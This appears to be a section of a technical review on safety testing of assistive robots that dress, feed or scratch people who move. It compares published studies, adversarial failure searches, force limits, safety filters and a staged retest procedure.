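Two recent studies tested physical robots with people who moved while the robot dressed them. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a robot on simulated arms that stayed still, because simulators handle cloth on a moving arm badly. They then continued its training with recordings of 192 real dressing attempts, including readings of the force on the robot's hand. These readings help when the sleeve hides the arm from the camera.

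Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dressing in Motion*, trained their robot with 210 demonstrations on people who held still. While the robot dresses someone, it tracks the uncovered part of the arm nearest the sleeve and shifts its planned path as the arm moves.

| | Robot with force readings (2025) | Robot with arm tracking (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12, aged 21 to 39 | 9, between 162 and 185 cm tall |
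| Movements | Lowering the arm, rubbing the nose, waving, using a phone, taking a bottle, scratching the head, and one improvised | Up and down, side to side, back and forth, waving, using a phone, taking an object |
| Garments | Two with long, narrow sleeves that don't stretch | Vest, shirt, windbreaker |
| Trials | 264, of which 168 used the new method | 252, of which 36 used the new method |
| Main comparisons | The same robot before the extra training; a robot that rejects actions likely to need too much force | The same robot without tracking; several other learned policies |
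| Safety threshold | 18 newtons | 120 newtons, and a momentum of 20 kg·m/s |
| Average share of the arm dressed | 85% | 88% |

The averages are similar, but one robot was allowed to push or pull with more than six times as much force as the other, which made its task easier. Its threshold exceeds the 100 newtons that Behrens and colleagues propose as a limit for clamping the forearm muscle, though the comparison is rough because a sleeve spreads a pull over a wide area.

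Hao and colleagues found that the robot did worst when people lowered their arm, covering only 60% of it, compared with 84% to 93% for the other movements. The sleeve hid the arm from the camera and sometimes caught beneath the elbow. Some participants also pulled the garment and the robot's hand down with considerable force. The robot had probably rarely encountered such force in training, where the sleeves were wide or stretchy. The instructions for those earlier sessions asked people to move "slower than you naturally would".

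The participants rated success, force, comfort and robustness to their movements from 1 to 7. Their average answer for the new robot was "agree", while the two comparison robots had median scores of 4 and 5. The differences were statistically significant except for the one most relevant here: people did not rate the new robot as significantly more robust to their movements than the version without the extra training.

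In the study by Sun and colleagues, participants rated the new method better than the others for comfort and freedom of movement. Arm tracking raised the share dressed from 50% to 83% with the windbreaker but did not improve it with the vest or shirt. With tracking, the share also rose from 83% to 100% for each of the four repetitive movements, but it fell from 60% to 50% for taking an object. Each movement had only about six trials, so one complete failure changes an average by about 17 points. The paper describes the 88% as a result over all 252 trials, but that total includes the trials of every other method.

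Sun and colleagues also tested how much arm movement it took before their robot's performance would drop. In 150 further trials, a person swung an arm by 20 to 100 cm, at rates from once every five seconds to once a second. The robot dressed less of the arm once the swings reached 80 cm at nearly one a second. A care provider can compare this limit with a resident's movements, which makes it more useful than an average. But the trials covered only smooth, regular swings, and a Parkinson's tremor, though much smaller, repeats at least four times as fast.

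In both studies, the arm mostly stayed still until it was partly inside the sleeve. Neither study tested what happens when a person pulls away as the garment approaches, which is an ordinary way to refuse it.

### Scripted and improvised movement

When people make the same scripted movements with every robot, differences in the results are more likely to come from the robots than from the people. A script also lets another laboratory repeat the test. But it can include only movements that the researchers thought of. If Hao and colleagues had left arm-lowering off their list, the average share of the upper arm dressed would have been 80% instead of 74%, and readers would not have known about the robot's worst weakness.

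Improvised movement can test the robot in ways that nobody planned. In the improvised trials, the robot dressed 86% of the arm, almost exactly its overall average. It may cope well with surprises, or polite volunteers in a laboratory may not improvise anything very difficult. Sun and colleagues also mention a test with unscripted movement, but they report figures only for the scripted patterns and the arm swings.

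Neither kind of trial searches for the worst case, because nobody chooses the next movement based on how badly the robot handled the last one. The expert in virtual reality came closest to doing so. A tester can turn failures from a simulated search into scripts for people to follow, as Bhatt and colleagues did when a person copied four simulated scenarios with a real arm. Trials with free movement can then help show whether people ever do such things without being asked.

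### A safe order of testing

Ethics committees should not allow testers to provoke a robot to see whether it will hit someone. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, recommend starting dangerous tests in simulation. For the physical tests that follow, they call for controlled fixtures, harmless substitutes, explicit stopping procedures and an independent person who can intervene. For a robot that touches people, this suggests four stages.

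1. **Simulation.** The tester runs the adversarial search, repeats the failures to rule out flukes, and repairs the worst of them.
2. **Virtual reality.** Volunteers, including some with the relevant impairments, interact with the simulated robot. The tester learns how they move and react, and whether they do anything like what the search found.
3. **An instrumented mannequin.** The real robot works on a dummy with force and pressure sensors, whose motorised arm replays the dangerous movements at full speed.
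4. **Consenting participants.** The robot runs with a low force limit and a stop control, and the movements begin small and slow.

The third stage, which uses a dummy, is the easiest to skip, but it is the only one that measures a real blow without hurting anybody. A tester can compare the blow's peak force with the contact limits for each part of the body. The dummy's arm has to move, so an ordinary shop mannequin is not enough. Clegg and colleagues had a real PR2 robot pull a hospital gown onto the arm of a humanoid robot, and the humanoid could in principle also replay a spasm. Even a good dummy doesn't have fragile skin, and Tsai and colleagues warn against presenting a force reading as direct evidence of injury.

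These stages also separate two questions that are dangerous to answer together. Researchers can check whether volunteers make a certain movement with no robot in the room, and use the mannequin to test how the robot responds to it, so nobody is exposed to the failure.

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a similar sequence of tests for a feeding robot. Nine able-bodied people tried it, the first author tested it on himself over a long period, and one man with a head-tracking interface used it at home for three days. After these tests, eight people with motor impairments used it in the laboratory.

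The stop control has to suit the person. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021), participants could hold the emergency button or have it on a table beside them, but someone in the middle of a spasm may not be able to press a button. They need a switch they can operate in another way, and a staff member with a second switch.

How the robot responds to the signal also matters. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds but tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. When the controller took account of the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by only 5 degrees. A dressing robot that freezes with a tight sleeve around a bent elbow may keep pulling on the arm, so letting go may be safer.

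### Reporting a rescue as a rescue

Good supervision makes a trial safer, but can also make the robot look safer than it is. Tsai and colleagues therefore want researchers to report outside intervention as a rescue, not as a success of the robot's own protections. Suppose a robot dresses 100 people. It finishes safely with 90, a member of staff pulls it away from the person's neck in eight cases, and it hurts two people. The injury rate would be 2%, but it could have been as high as 10% without the staff, and a person using the robot at home might have nobody to step in.

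A stop requested by the participant should also count as a rescue, because some users could not have made the request. A stop triggered by an automatic force limit need not count as one if the finished product will have the same limit. Hao and colleagues ended a trial when the sleeve reached the shoulder, the robot ran out of time or made no progress, the participant asked to stop, or the force passed 18 newtons. The share of the arm dressed doesn't distinguish these endings, so testers should also publish how many trials ended in each way.

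### The people missing from the trials

None of the movement studies described so far in this section set out to recruit people who move involuntarily. Assistive VR Gym admitted only able-bodied adults without cognitive or visual impairments or epilepsy. Nearly half of user studies of physically assistive robots include nobody with the disability that the robot is meant for, according to Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024) in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*. Of the human-robot interaction studies reviewed in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), only 18.1% reported whether participants had a disability, and 13 studies deliberately excluded people with certain disabilities or forms of neurodivergence.

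Some of the reasons are practical. Researchers often recruit students, and disabled people face barriers to attending university. Visiting a laboratory may require a carer, a suitable vehicle and changes to meal and medicine times. The trials are also tiring. In the sessions that Hao and colleagues used to collect training data, most participants had tired arms by the end, even though the oldest was 29.

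Safety is another reason. The bite-transfer study used six non-disabled people because of COVID-19 and safety concerns. An untested robot poses a greater risk to a person whose head may jerk towards a fork, so researchers leave that person out, and the robot remains untested for people like them. Someone with advanced dementia may also be unable to give informed consent, an ethical obstacle that better transport won't remove.

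Nanavati and colleagues describe ways to reduce the practical obstacles. One team took its robot arm to a trade fair for rehabilitation and care and ran sessions with 24 disabled participants in four days. Another had ten people with motor impairments control a distant robot from home, and later took a robot to one man's house for several week-long stays. Remote control is safe and convenient, but researchers can't use it to test a robot that has to touch the user.

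At least one study of physical contact did include people with spasms. In *Feel the Bite*, Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) built a robot that places food inside the mouth of people who can't lean forward. First, an occupational therapist taught 15 people without mobility limitations to imitate a spasm by moving suddenly forward on cue as the fork approached. A robot that had located the mouth only once kept moving forward, while one that tracked the mouth continuously drew back.

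In another test, 14 people acted out a spasm with the utensil already in their mouth. A robot that continued towards its target pressed significantly harder than one that yielded. However, the researchers told the robots what kind of contact it was. When the robot's software had to recognise the contact from sensor data, it scored 0.72 out of 1, and additional training on each person raised this only to 0.77. The software had also learned from acted spasms, so real ones might be harder to recognise.

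Jenamani and colleagues then used the robot to feed 13 people who need help with eating, at two research sites and in one participant's home. Three have spasms that can come without warning, one because of multiple sclerosis and two because of spinal cord injuries. The participants rated the robot as safe and comfortable, and one of the three said it would be perfect if the device "wiggles with you" during a spasm. The results are mainly ratings and comments, so they don't show how often the robot would respond correctly to a real spasm.

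Three people are far too few to estimate that, but they could help at much less risk by wearing motion sensors during an ordinary day with no robot present. The tester could then replay their recorded spasms on a mannequin as often as necessary.

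## Making the robot more robust and testing it again

A developer who has found realistic failures can train the robot further, or add a separate program that monitors the robot during use and slows, stops or corrects it. Either repair can backfire. When researchers retrained the runner in the simulated sport experiments, a new adversary still tripped it. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that the retrained player also did worse against its original, ordinary opponent. A retest therefore has to look for new failures and check that the robot still helps people who behave normally.

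He and colleagues (2023) compared four ways of training the itch-scratching robot. A lower area under the natural-adversarial frontier (AUC) means a more robust robot.

| Training | AUC | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with one simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| With three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which infers a description of the person | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard, then more training with failures found by the search | 0.473 | 100% |

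He and colleagues write that the existing methods (the middle two rows) improve on standard training in AUC, but by their own figures, PALM had a worse AUC and a lower success rate than standard training. The gaps between the first three robots may also be due to chance. The comparison gives only one AUC per method, and two robots trained in the standard way with different random seeds had visibly different frontiers.

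### Training with several simulated people

The second robot in the table is based on an idea that Czempin and Gleave tested in two simple competitive games. They trained one player against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents trained against a frozen copy of the player, then the player trained against all the frozen opponents, and the two steps repeated. With 80 opponents, this takes 81 times as much computation as ordinary self-play.

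To test the result, they froze the player and trained new adversaries against it for up to twice as long as the player itself had trained. In Laser Tag, where two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million time steps on average to beat a player that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Players trained against a population of opponents took longer to beat, especially when the population was larger. In the other game, using more than two opponents did not significantly improve robustness. This test measures how much training an adversary needs to find a failure, so a good result doesn't mean there are no failures.

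He and colleagues adapted the method by co-optimising a robot with three simulated people and then training a new robot to work with all three. These people share the robot's reward, so they try to help it, whereas Czempin and Gleave's opponents try to win. The new robot therefore practised only with cooperative people, which may be why its AUC improved so little. Its success rate on ordinary attempts fell to 83%, and few care homes would accept a robot that fails about one time in six for such a small gain.

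### Inferring who the person is

PALM, which He and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to work out what kind of person the robot is helping. At each time step, it does the following:

1. A network called the encoder reads the last four time steps, including what the robot observed and how the person moved.
2. The encoder compresses this history into four numbers, $z$, which serve as a description of the person.
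3. Another network, the decoder, uses $z$ to predict the person's next movement.
4. The robot's policy receives $z$ together with the current observations and chooses an action.

The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ and decoder $\mathcal{D}$ learn by reducing

$$\lVert \mathcal{D}(z) - a^H_{t+1} \rVert^2 + c\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{E}(\tau)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}\big)$$

where $a^H_{t+1}$ is the person's next movement, $\tau$ is the recent history and $c$ is a weight. The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the descriptions close to a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$, which encourages similar people to get similar numbers.

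The encoder and decoder learn without a reward, so they can keep learning with a real user after training ends. He et al. let the robot make 25 attempts with a new person, then adjusted the encoder and decoder in one to five small steps to predict that person better.

They tested PALM on itch scratching and on a simpler task in which a two-jointed arm must move a person to a hidden target, using only the force of the person's push as a clue. The table gives the normalised reward with unfamiliar people.

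| Task | Network with a short memory | PALM without the prediction error | PALM | PALM after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a person to a hidden target | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Scratching, itch somewhere along a line | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Scratching, itch anywhere on the arms | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| The same, with people who move more or less | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

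PALM beat the network with a short memory in every task. In scratching, however, learning to predict movements added little, and in the line version PALM did slightly better without it. Most of PALM's advantage in scratching probably comes from other differences, such as its policy also receiving the current observations directly.

He and colleagues also tried a bathing task, in which only the person knew which 10 cm patch of the forearm needed washing. PALM again did best with unfamiliar people, but by a smaller margin. The researchers suggest that the robot could do well simply by keeping contact with the forearm while the person turned it.

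In all these tests, an "unfamiliar" person is a cooperative one whose target is in a new place. PALM's poor AUC is consistent with this, since its encoder was trained only to represent people who help. The comparison in the 2023 paper may also be slightly unfair to PALM, which trained with itches anywhere on both arms, while the standard robot had to learn only two possible locations.

### Training on the failures that the search found

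To make the robot with the lowest AUC, He and colleagues first traced the frontier of the standard robot. They then picked by hand the adversarial people who had a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and gave the robot its lowest rewards. Finally, they resumed the robot's training, using these people in 15% of attempts and the original simulated person in the rest.

The AUC fell by a quarter and the success rate stayed at 100%. Keeping the original person in most training attempts presumably helped, because a robot that trains only with people who make it fail could learn to keep away from everyone. Czempin and Gleave describe another safeguard, from research on self-driving cars, which penalises the policy during training for departing from its original behaviour.

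The adversarial people may not have produced the whole improvement. The repaired robot also trained for longer than the standard one, and He and colleagues report no control robot that had the same extra training with only the original person. Another laboratory picking the failures by hand might choose different ones.

### Whether the retest was a new search

Testing a repaired robot only with the old adversaries shows little about its robustness, because they learned to exploit the robot as it was before the repair. Czempin and Gleave criticise an earlier study of hardened game-playing agents for this reason. He et al. avoided this problem by using RIGID to trace a frontier for each of the four robots, which involves training new adversaries against each one.

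But they don't say whether these searches used new random seeds. An adversary that starts from the same weights as before may move towards the same failures, which the repaired robot has already trained against, and miss others that it would have found from a different start.

They also don't mention a separate reference set, which could directly affect the AUC. The discriminator's naturalness score may depend partly on how the robot moves. If the repaired robot has learned to back away when the arm jerks, and the reference attempts contain no such retreat, the whole scene may be scored as unnatural even though the person did nothing new. That moves the point left on the plot and can lower the AUC without making anyone safer.

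The drop from 0.630 to 0.473 is still the best published evidence that training on found failures makes an assistive robot more robust. It comes from one task and, as far as the paper shows, one repaired robot.

### Practising with the hardest style of cooperation

In *Robustifying a Policy in Multi-Agent RL with Diverse Cooperative Behaviors*, Osa and Harada (2024) look for difficult people during training instead of afterwards. They train a robot in Assistive Gym to feed a simulated person who behaves in a range of styles.

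1. Before each attempt, the program chooses two numbers between −1 and 1. These numbers, written $z$, set the person's style until the attempt ends.
2. In about half of the attempts, the program picks $z$ at random. In the others, it draws several candidates, estimates the reward each would lead to, and uses the one with the lowest estimate.
3. The robot and the person carry out the attempt, and both learn to raise their shared reward.
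4. The person earns a bonus if a separate network can guess $z$ from the person's behaviour, so different values of $z$ have to produce different movements.

Osa and Harada call the choice of the lowest estimate *adversarial style sampling*. The overall aim is

$$\max_{\pi_R,\,\pi_H}\ \min_{p(z)}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}\big[R(\pi_R,\ \pi_H(z))\big]$$

The person always tries to be fed, and the styles differ mainly in how the head moves towards the spoon. The search therefore covers only people who cooperate, as with GOAT and the rational adversaries from research on games, and would not produce a patient who turns away.

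Osa and Harada retested each robot with people who had trained separately, with other robots and a different learning algorithm. Each cell gives the average total reward with the robot's own training partner, then the average and standard deviation with the unfamiliar people.

| Robot | Standard training | Varied styles, chosen at random | Varied styles with adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
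| PR2 | 114.9 → 47.0 ± 81.8 | 98.4 → 87.8 ± 62.4 | 114.3 → 77.1 ± 67.8 |
| Jaco | 107.7 → 81.7 ± 84.8 | 97.5 → 84.6 ± 92.2 | 101.0 → 89.1 ± 82.4 |
| Baxter | 105.9 → 60.3 ± 73.1 | 103.9 → 103.0 ± 63.4 | 120.5 → 104.7 ± 47.9 |
| Sawyer | 107.1 → 49.1 ± 95.9 | 115.9 → 79.1 ± 79.1 | 111.7 → 87.8 ± 68.3 |

With unfamiliar people, the four robots earned an average reward of about 60 after standard training, 89 after training with varied styles, and 90 when adversarial sampling was added. Nearly all of the gain came from varying the styles, and the PR2 did worse with adversarial sampling added than with varied styles alone. Osa and Harada nonetheless credit adversarial sampling with a further improvement. The evidence for this is stronger in another set of robots, trained with an algorithm called TD3, where adversarial sampling raised the reward on all four, from an average of 56 to 77.

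The spreads are so large that the smaller differences mean little. Osa and Harada say that the standard deviations are across five random seeds. If so, the standard error of the PR2's 77.1 is $67.8/\sqrt{5} \approx 30$, and even the gap between 77.1 and 47.0 could be chance. They report significant differences, so they presumably counted every attempt separately in their test, although attempts by the same pair are not independent. The spread also matters to the person being fed, because a robot with an average of 77 and a standard deviation of 68 probably has some attempts that go much worse than the average suggests.

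### People who try to make the robot fail

Real people can also play the adversary. In an early experiment from *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), 25 people tried to pull objects out of a simulated robot's grip. Each person worked with one of five objects for about ten minutes and used the keyboard to apply a force in one of six directions. The robot scored 1 for keeping hold of the object, 0 for failing to pick it up, and somewhere in between if the person pulled it away. The participants didn't know that the robot was learning from them.

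Afterwards, the researchers tested each robot with random pushes. The first column of figures averages the five people who trained with each object.

| Object | Trained with people | Trained with a simulated adversary | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 40% | 38% | 4% |
| T-shape | 47% | 54% | 34% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Round nut | 46% | 50% | 40% |
| Stick | 67% | 54% | 18% |

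An adversary helped most with the bottle and the stick, which are easy to pick up badly. A robot that trains alone gets full reward for a weak grip, so its training doesn't favour a better one. Duan and colleagues expected people to be better adversaries than the simulated one because people understand how objects behave, but found no significant difference. One participant stopped using the pushes that were difficult for the robot and seemed to be helping it.

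The experiment shows that a robot can learn from people who work against it, but the retest used random pushes rather than a new adversary. The people were also pulling at a simulated object, so we can conclude little from the result about a robot that touches them.

### Monitoring force during dressing

Training can't prepare a robot for everything, so a developer also needs protection that works when the policy fails. Rafiq, James and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, built such protection for a robot arm that pulls a jacket sleeve onto a seated person. To set its limits, they measured the forces an occupational therapist applied while dressing seven healthy people who held their arms in postures typical after a stroke.

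The robot treats forces up to 15 newtons as normal and forces from 15 to 35 newtons as a possible snag. Above 35 newtons, it pauses and lets its arm give way. It then uses a text chatbot to ask the person to free the sleeve, or it backs off and tries another path. If neither works, it abandons the task and returns to its starting position. A person who reports pain can ask the robot to slow down, and if it is already at its lowest speed, it stops dressing them.

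In tests with deliberately created snags, the robot resolved 25 of 31 serious snags with the person's help, and the person ended the task in the other six. On its own, the robot resolved 20 of 23. In all three trials without protection, the force reached 40 to 60 newtons and the person had to press the emergency stop.

These results are encouraging for snags, but they come from two healthy members of the research group. They also provide little evidence about sudden movement. In the one snag for which Rafiq and colleagues give exact times, the force took more than seven seconds to climb from 15 to 35 newtons. The robot paused within 5 milliseconds of the force crossing the limit, but its arm didn't begin to give way until 0.4 seconds later. A patient's arm moving at 2 metres per second would travel 80 cm in that time. The chatbot can't help somebody who can't type during a spasm or doesn't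 understand the question.

The 35-newton limit lies between the limits of 18 and 120 newtons that the two dressing studies with moving participants used, so researchers don't agree on where to set it. The right limit may also depend on the patient.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* acts earlier than a force monitor. It checks each action before the robot carries it out and changes the action if it would lead to danger. One common type uses a *control barrier function* $h$, a safety margin that is positive while the robot is safe. If the policy proposes the action $u_{\text{policy}}$, the filter finds the closest permitted action $u$:

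$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $\dot{h}$ is how fast the margin changes, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up the margin. For example, let $h$ be the distance to the person's face minus 10 cm, and let $\alpha$ be 2 per second. If the face stays still, the robot may approach at up to 20 cm per second when it is 20 cm away, but only at up to 2 cm per second when it is 11 cm away.

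The guarantee depends on the filter having accurate position data for everything. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) tested filters on a simulated humanoid robot that reached for targets among static obstacles. The table gives the number of time steps the robot spent in collision.

| Filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
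| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

Four of the filters look equally safe with five obstacles, but they differ widely with more. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the filters distances that contained errors or arrived up to ten time steps late. The potential-field filter got much worse with errors, yet had the fewest collisions with delays. In some runs, the filter repeatedly found no action that met all the constraints at once. The study covers a single benchmark task and few random seeds, which may be why some filters had fewer collisions with 30 obstacles than with 15. Even so, a dressing robot gets this kind of bad information when its camera loses sight of the arm under a sleeve, so a retest should include errors and delays.

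A filter can also make a policy perform worse if the policy trained without it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a four-legged robot in a game where an attacker must get past a defender to reach a line. A player loses at once by falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. They trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot unsafe, then trained the playing policy with that filter on and kept it on for the tests. For comparison, they added the filter to policies that had trained without it. These are the results in simulation.

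| How the policy learned to be safe | Wins without filter | Wins with filter added later | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training attempt ends at a violation | 68% | 46% | 70% | 69% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51% | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Adjustable penalty | 63% | 50% | 68% | 76% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22% | 31% | 47% | 71% |

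The policy trained with the filter won 78% of its games and stayed safe in 88%. Adding the filter after training usually improved safety but made three of the four policies win many fewer games. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps selecting unsafe actions, so the filter keeps interrupting it.

A physical robot then played against a human, ten times in each role. The robot that had trained with the filter succeeded in 70% of trials in both roles, and was safe in 80% when attacking and 90% when defending. The best alternative succeeded in 50% of trials when attacking and 60% when defending, and was safe in 60% and 80%. These differences amount to only one or two trials each. Another robot was safe in all ten of its defending trials but never stopped the human, which is one more reason to report safety and success separately.

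### When touching the person is the purpose

The advice to train with the filter switched on should also apply to care robots. If a dressing robot's force limit is switched on only after training, the robot may repeatedly stop and start as it pulls a sleeve up a patient's arm. A robot trained with the limit active can learn to guide the sleeve without triggering it.

Ghosh and colleagues' definition of danger does not carry over to physical assistance, because it counts any contact with an obstacle as a collision, which would rule out washing an arm. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that overly cautious limits on distance and speed can rule out useful contact, and that guarantees based on force limits hold only if the models of contact and injury are right. In some cases, deliberate touch makes an assistant more robust. *Learning to Assist* (2026) trained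 a simulated caregiver to help people up and tested it on people with physical limitations it hadn't encountered in training. The caregiver coped well, but did much worse when trained without the reward for contact.

A filter for care therefore has to limit how the robot touches someone. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) develops barrier functions for continuous contact of the kind used in rehabilitation. *ContactRL* (2025) limits the energy of the robot's motion and aims to keep contact below 50 newtons:

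$$\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 \le 0.30 \text{ joules}$$

With the paper's mass of 0.93 kg, this allows speeds up to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.30/0.93} \approx 0.8$ metres per second. An energy limit softens blows, but it doesn't account for the person's own speed or prevent slow crushing, so a care robot also needs a separate limit on force or pressure.

Limiting all motion equally also slows the robot when it needs to get out of the way. *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation* (Zanella, Roozing and Califano, 2026) limits only the energy directed towards the expected contact. In experiments on a physical robot arm, the robot reached about four times the peak speed under the same energy budget, and it could retreat freely. This would suit a robot whose patient starts to flail. However, the method needs to know where the contact will come from, and an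 adversarial search would be a good way to find movements that bring the patient's arm in from another side.

### A procedure for the retest

None of these studies combines everything that a convincing retest needs. For an assistive robot, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Before any repair, divide the recorded people into two groups. The developer may use one group for training and repairs. The tester keeps the other as the reference set for the retest, so that no person appears in both.
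2. Freeze the repaired robot with its force monitor and safety filter running as they would in use. An adversary may find a way to exploit the filter itself, for example by making it stop the robot with a sleeve tight around the elbow.
3. Replay the old failures. The robot should now cope with them, but this only confirms that the repair did what the developer intended.
4. Train new adversaries from scratch against the repaired robot, with new random seeds and at least as many training runs as the original search. Record how much training each one needs before the robot fails.
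5. Score the human policies from before and after the repair with the same discriminator, trained on the separate reference set and using only the person's movements. Compare the full curves and the worst forces on each part of the body as well as the AUC.
6. Repeat the repair from several random seeds. If the AUC varies more between these robots than it fell after the repair, the improvement may be luck.
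7. Test the robot with ordinary users who had no part in its training, and record successes, time taken, forces, and every stop or rescue.

If the new search finds a serious failure, the developer has to repair the robot and start again. After several rounds, the robot may be well prepared for only one kind of search. The developer would therefore be wise to save a different method for the final test, such as a quality-diversity search they have never used for repairs.

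The check with ordinary users needs more people than most of the studies here had. Suppose 59 users each try the robot once and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures would be $0.95^{59} \approx 5\%$, so the tester could be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%.
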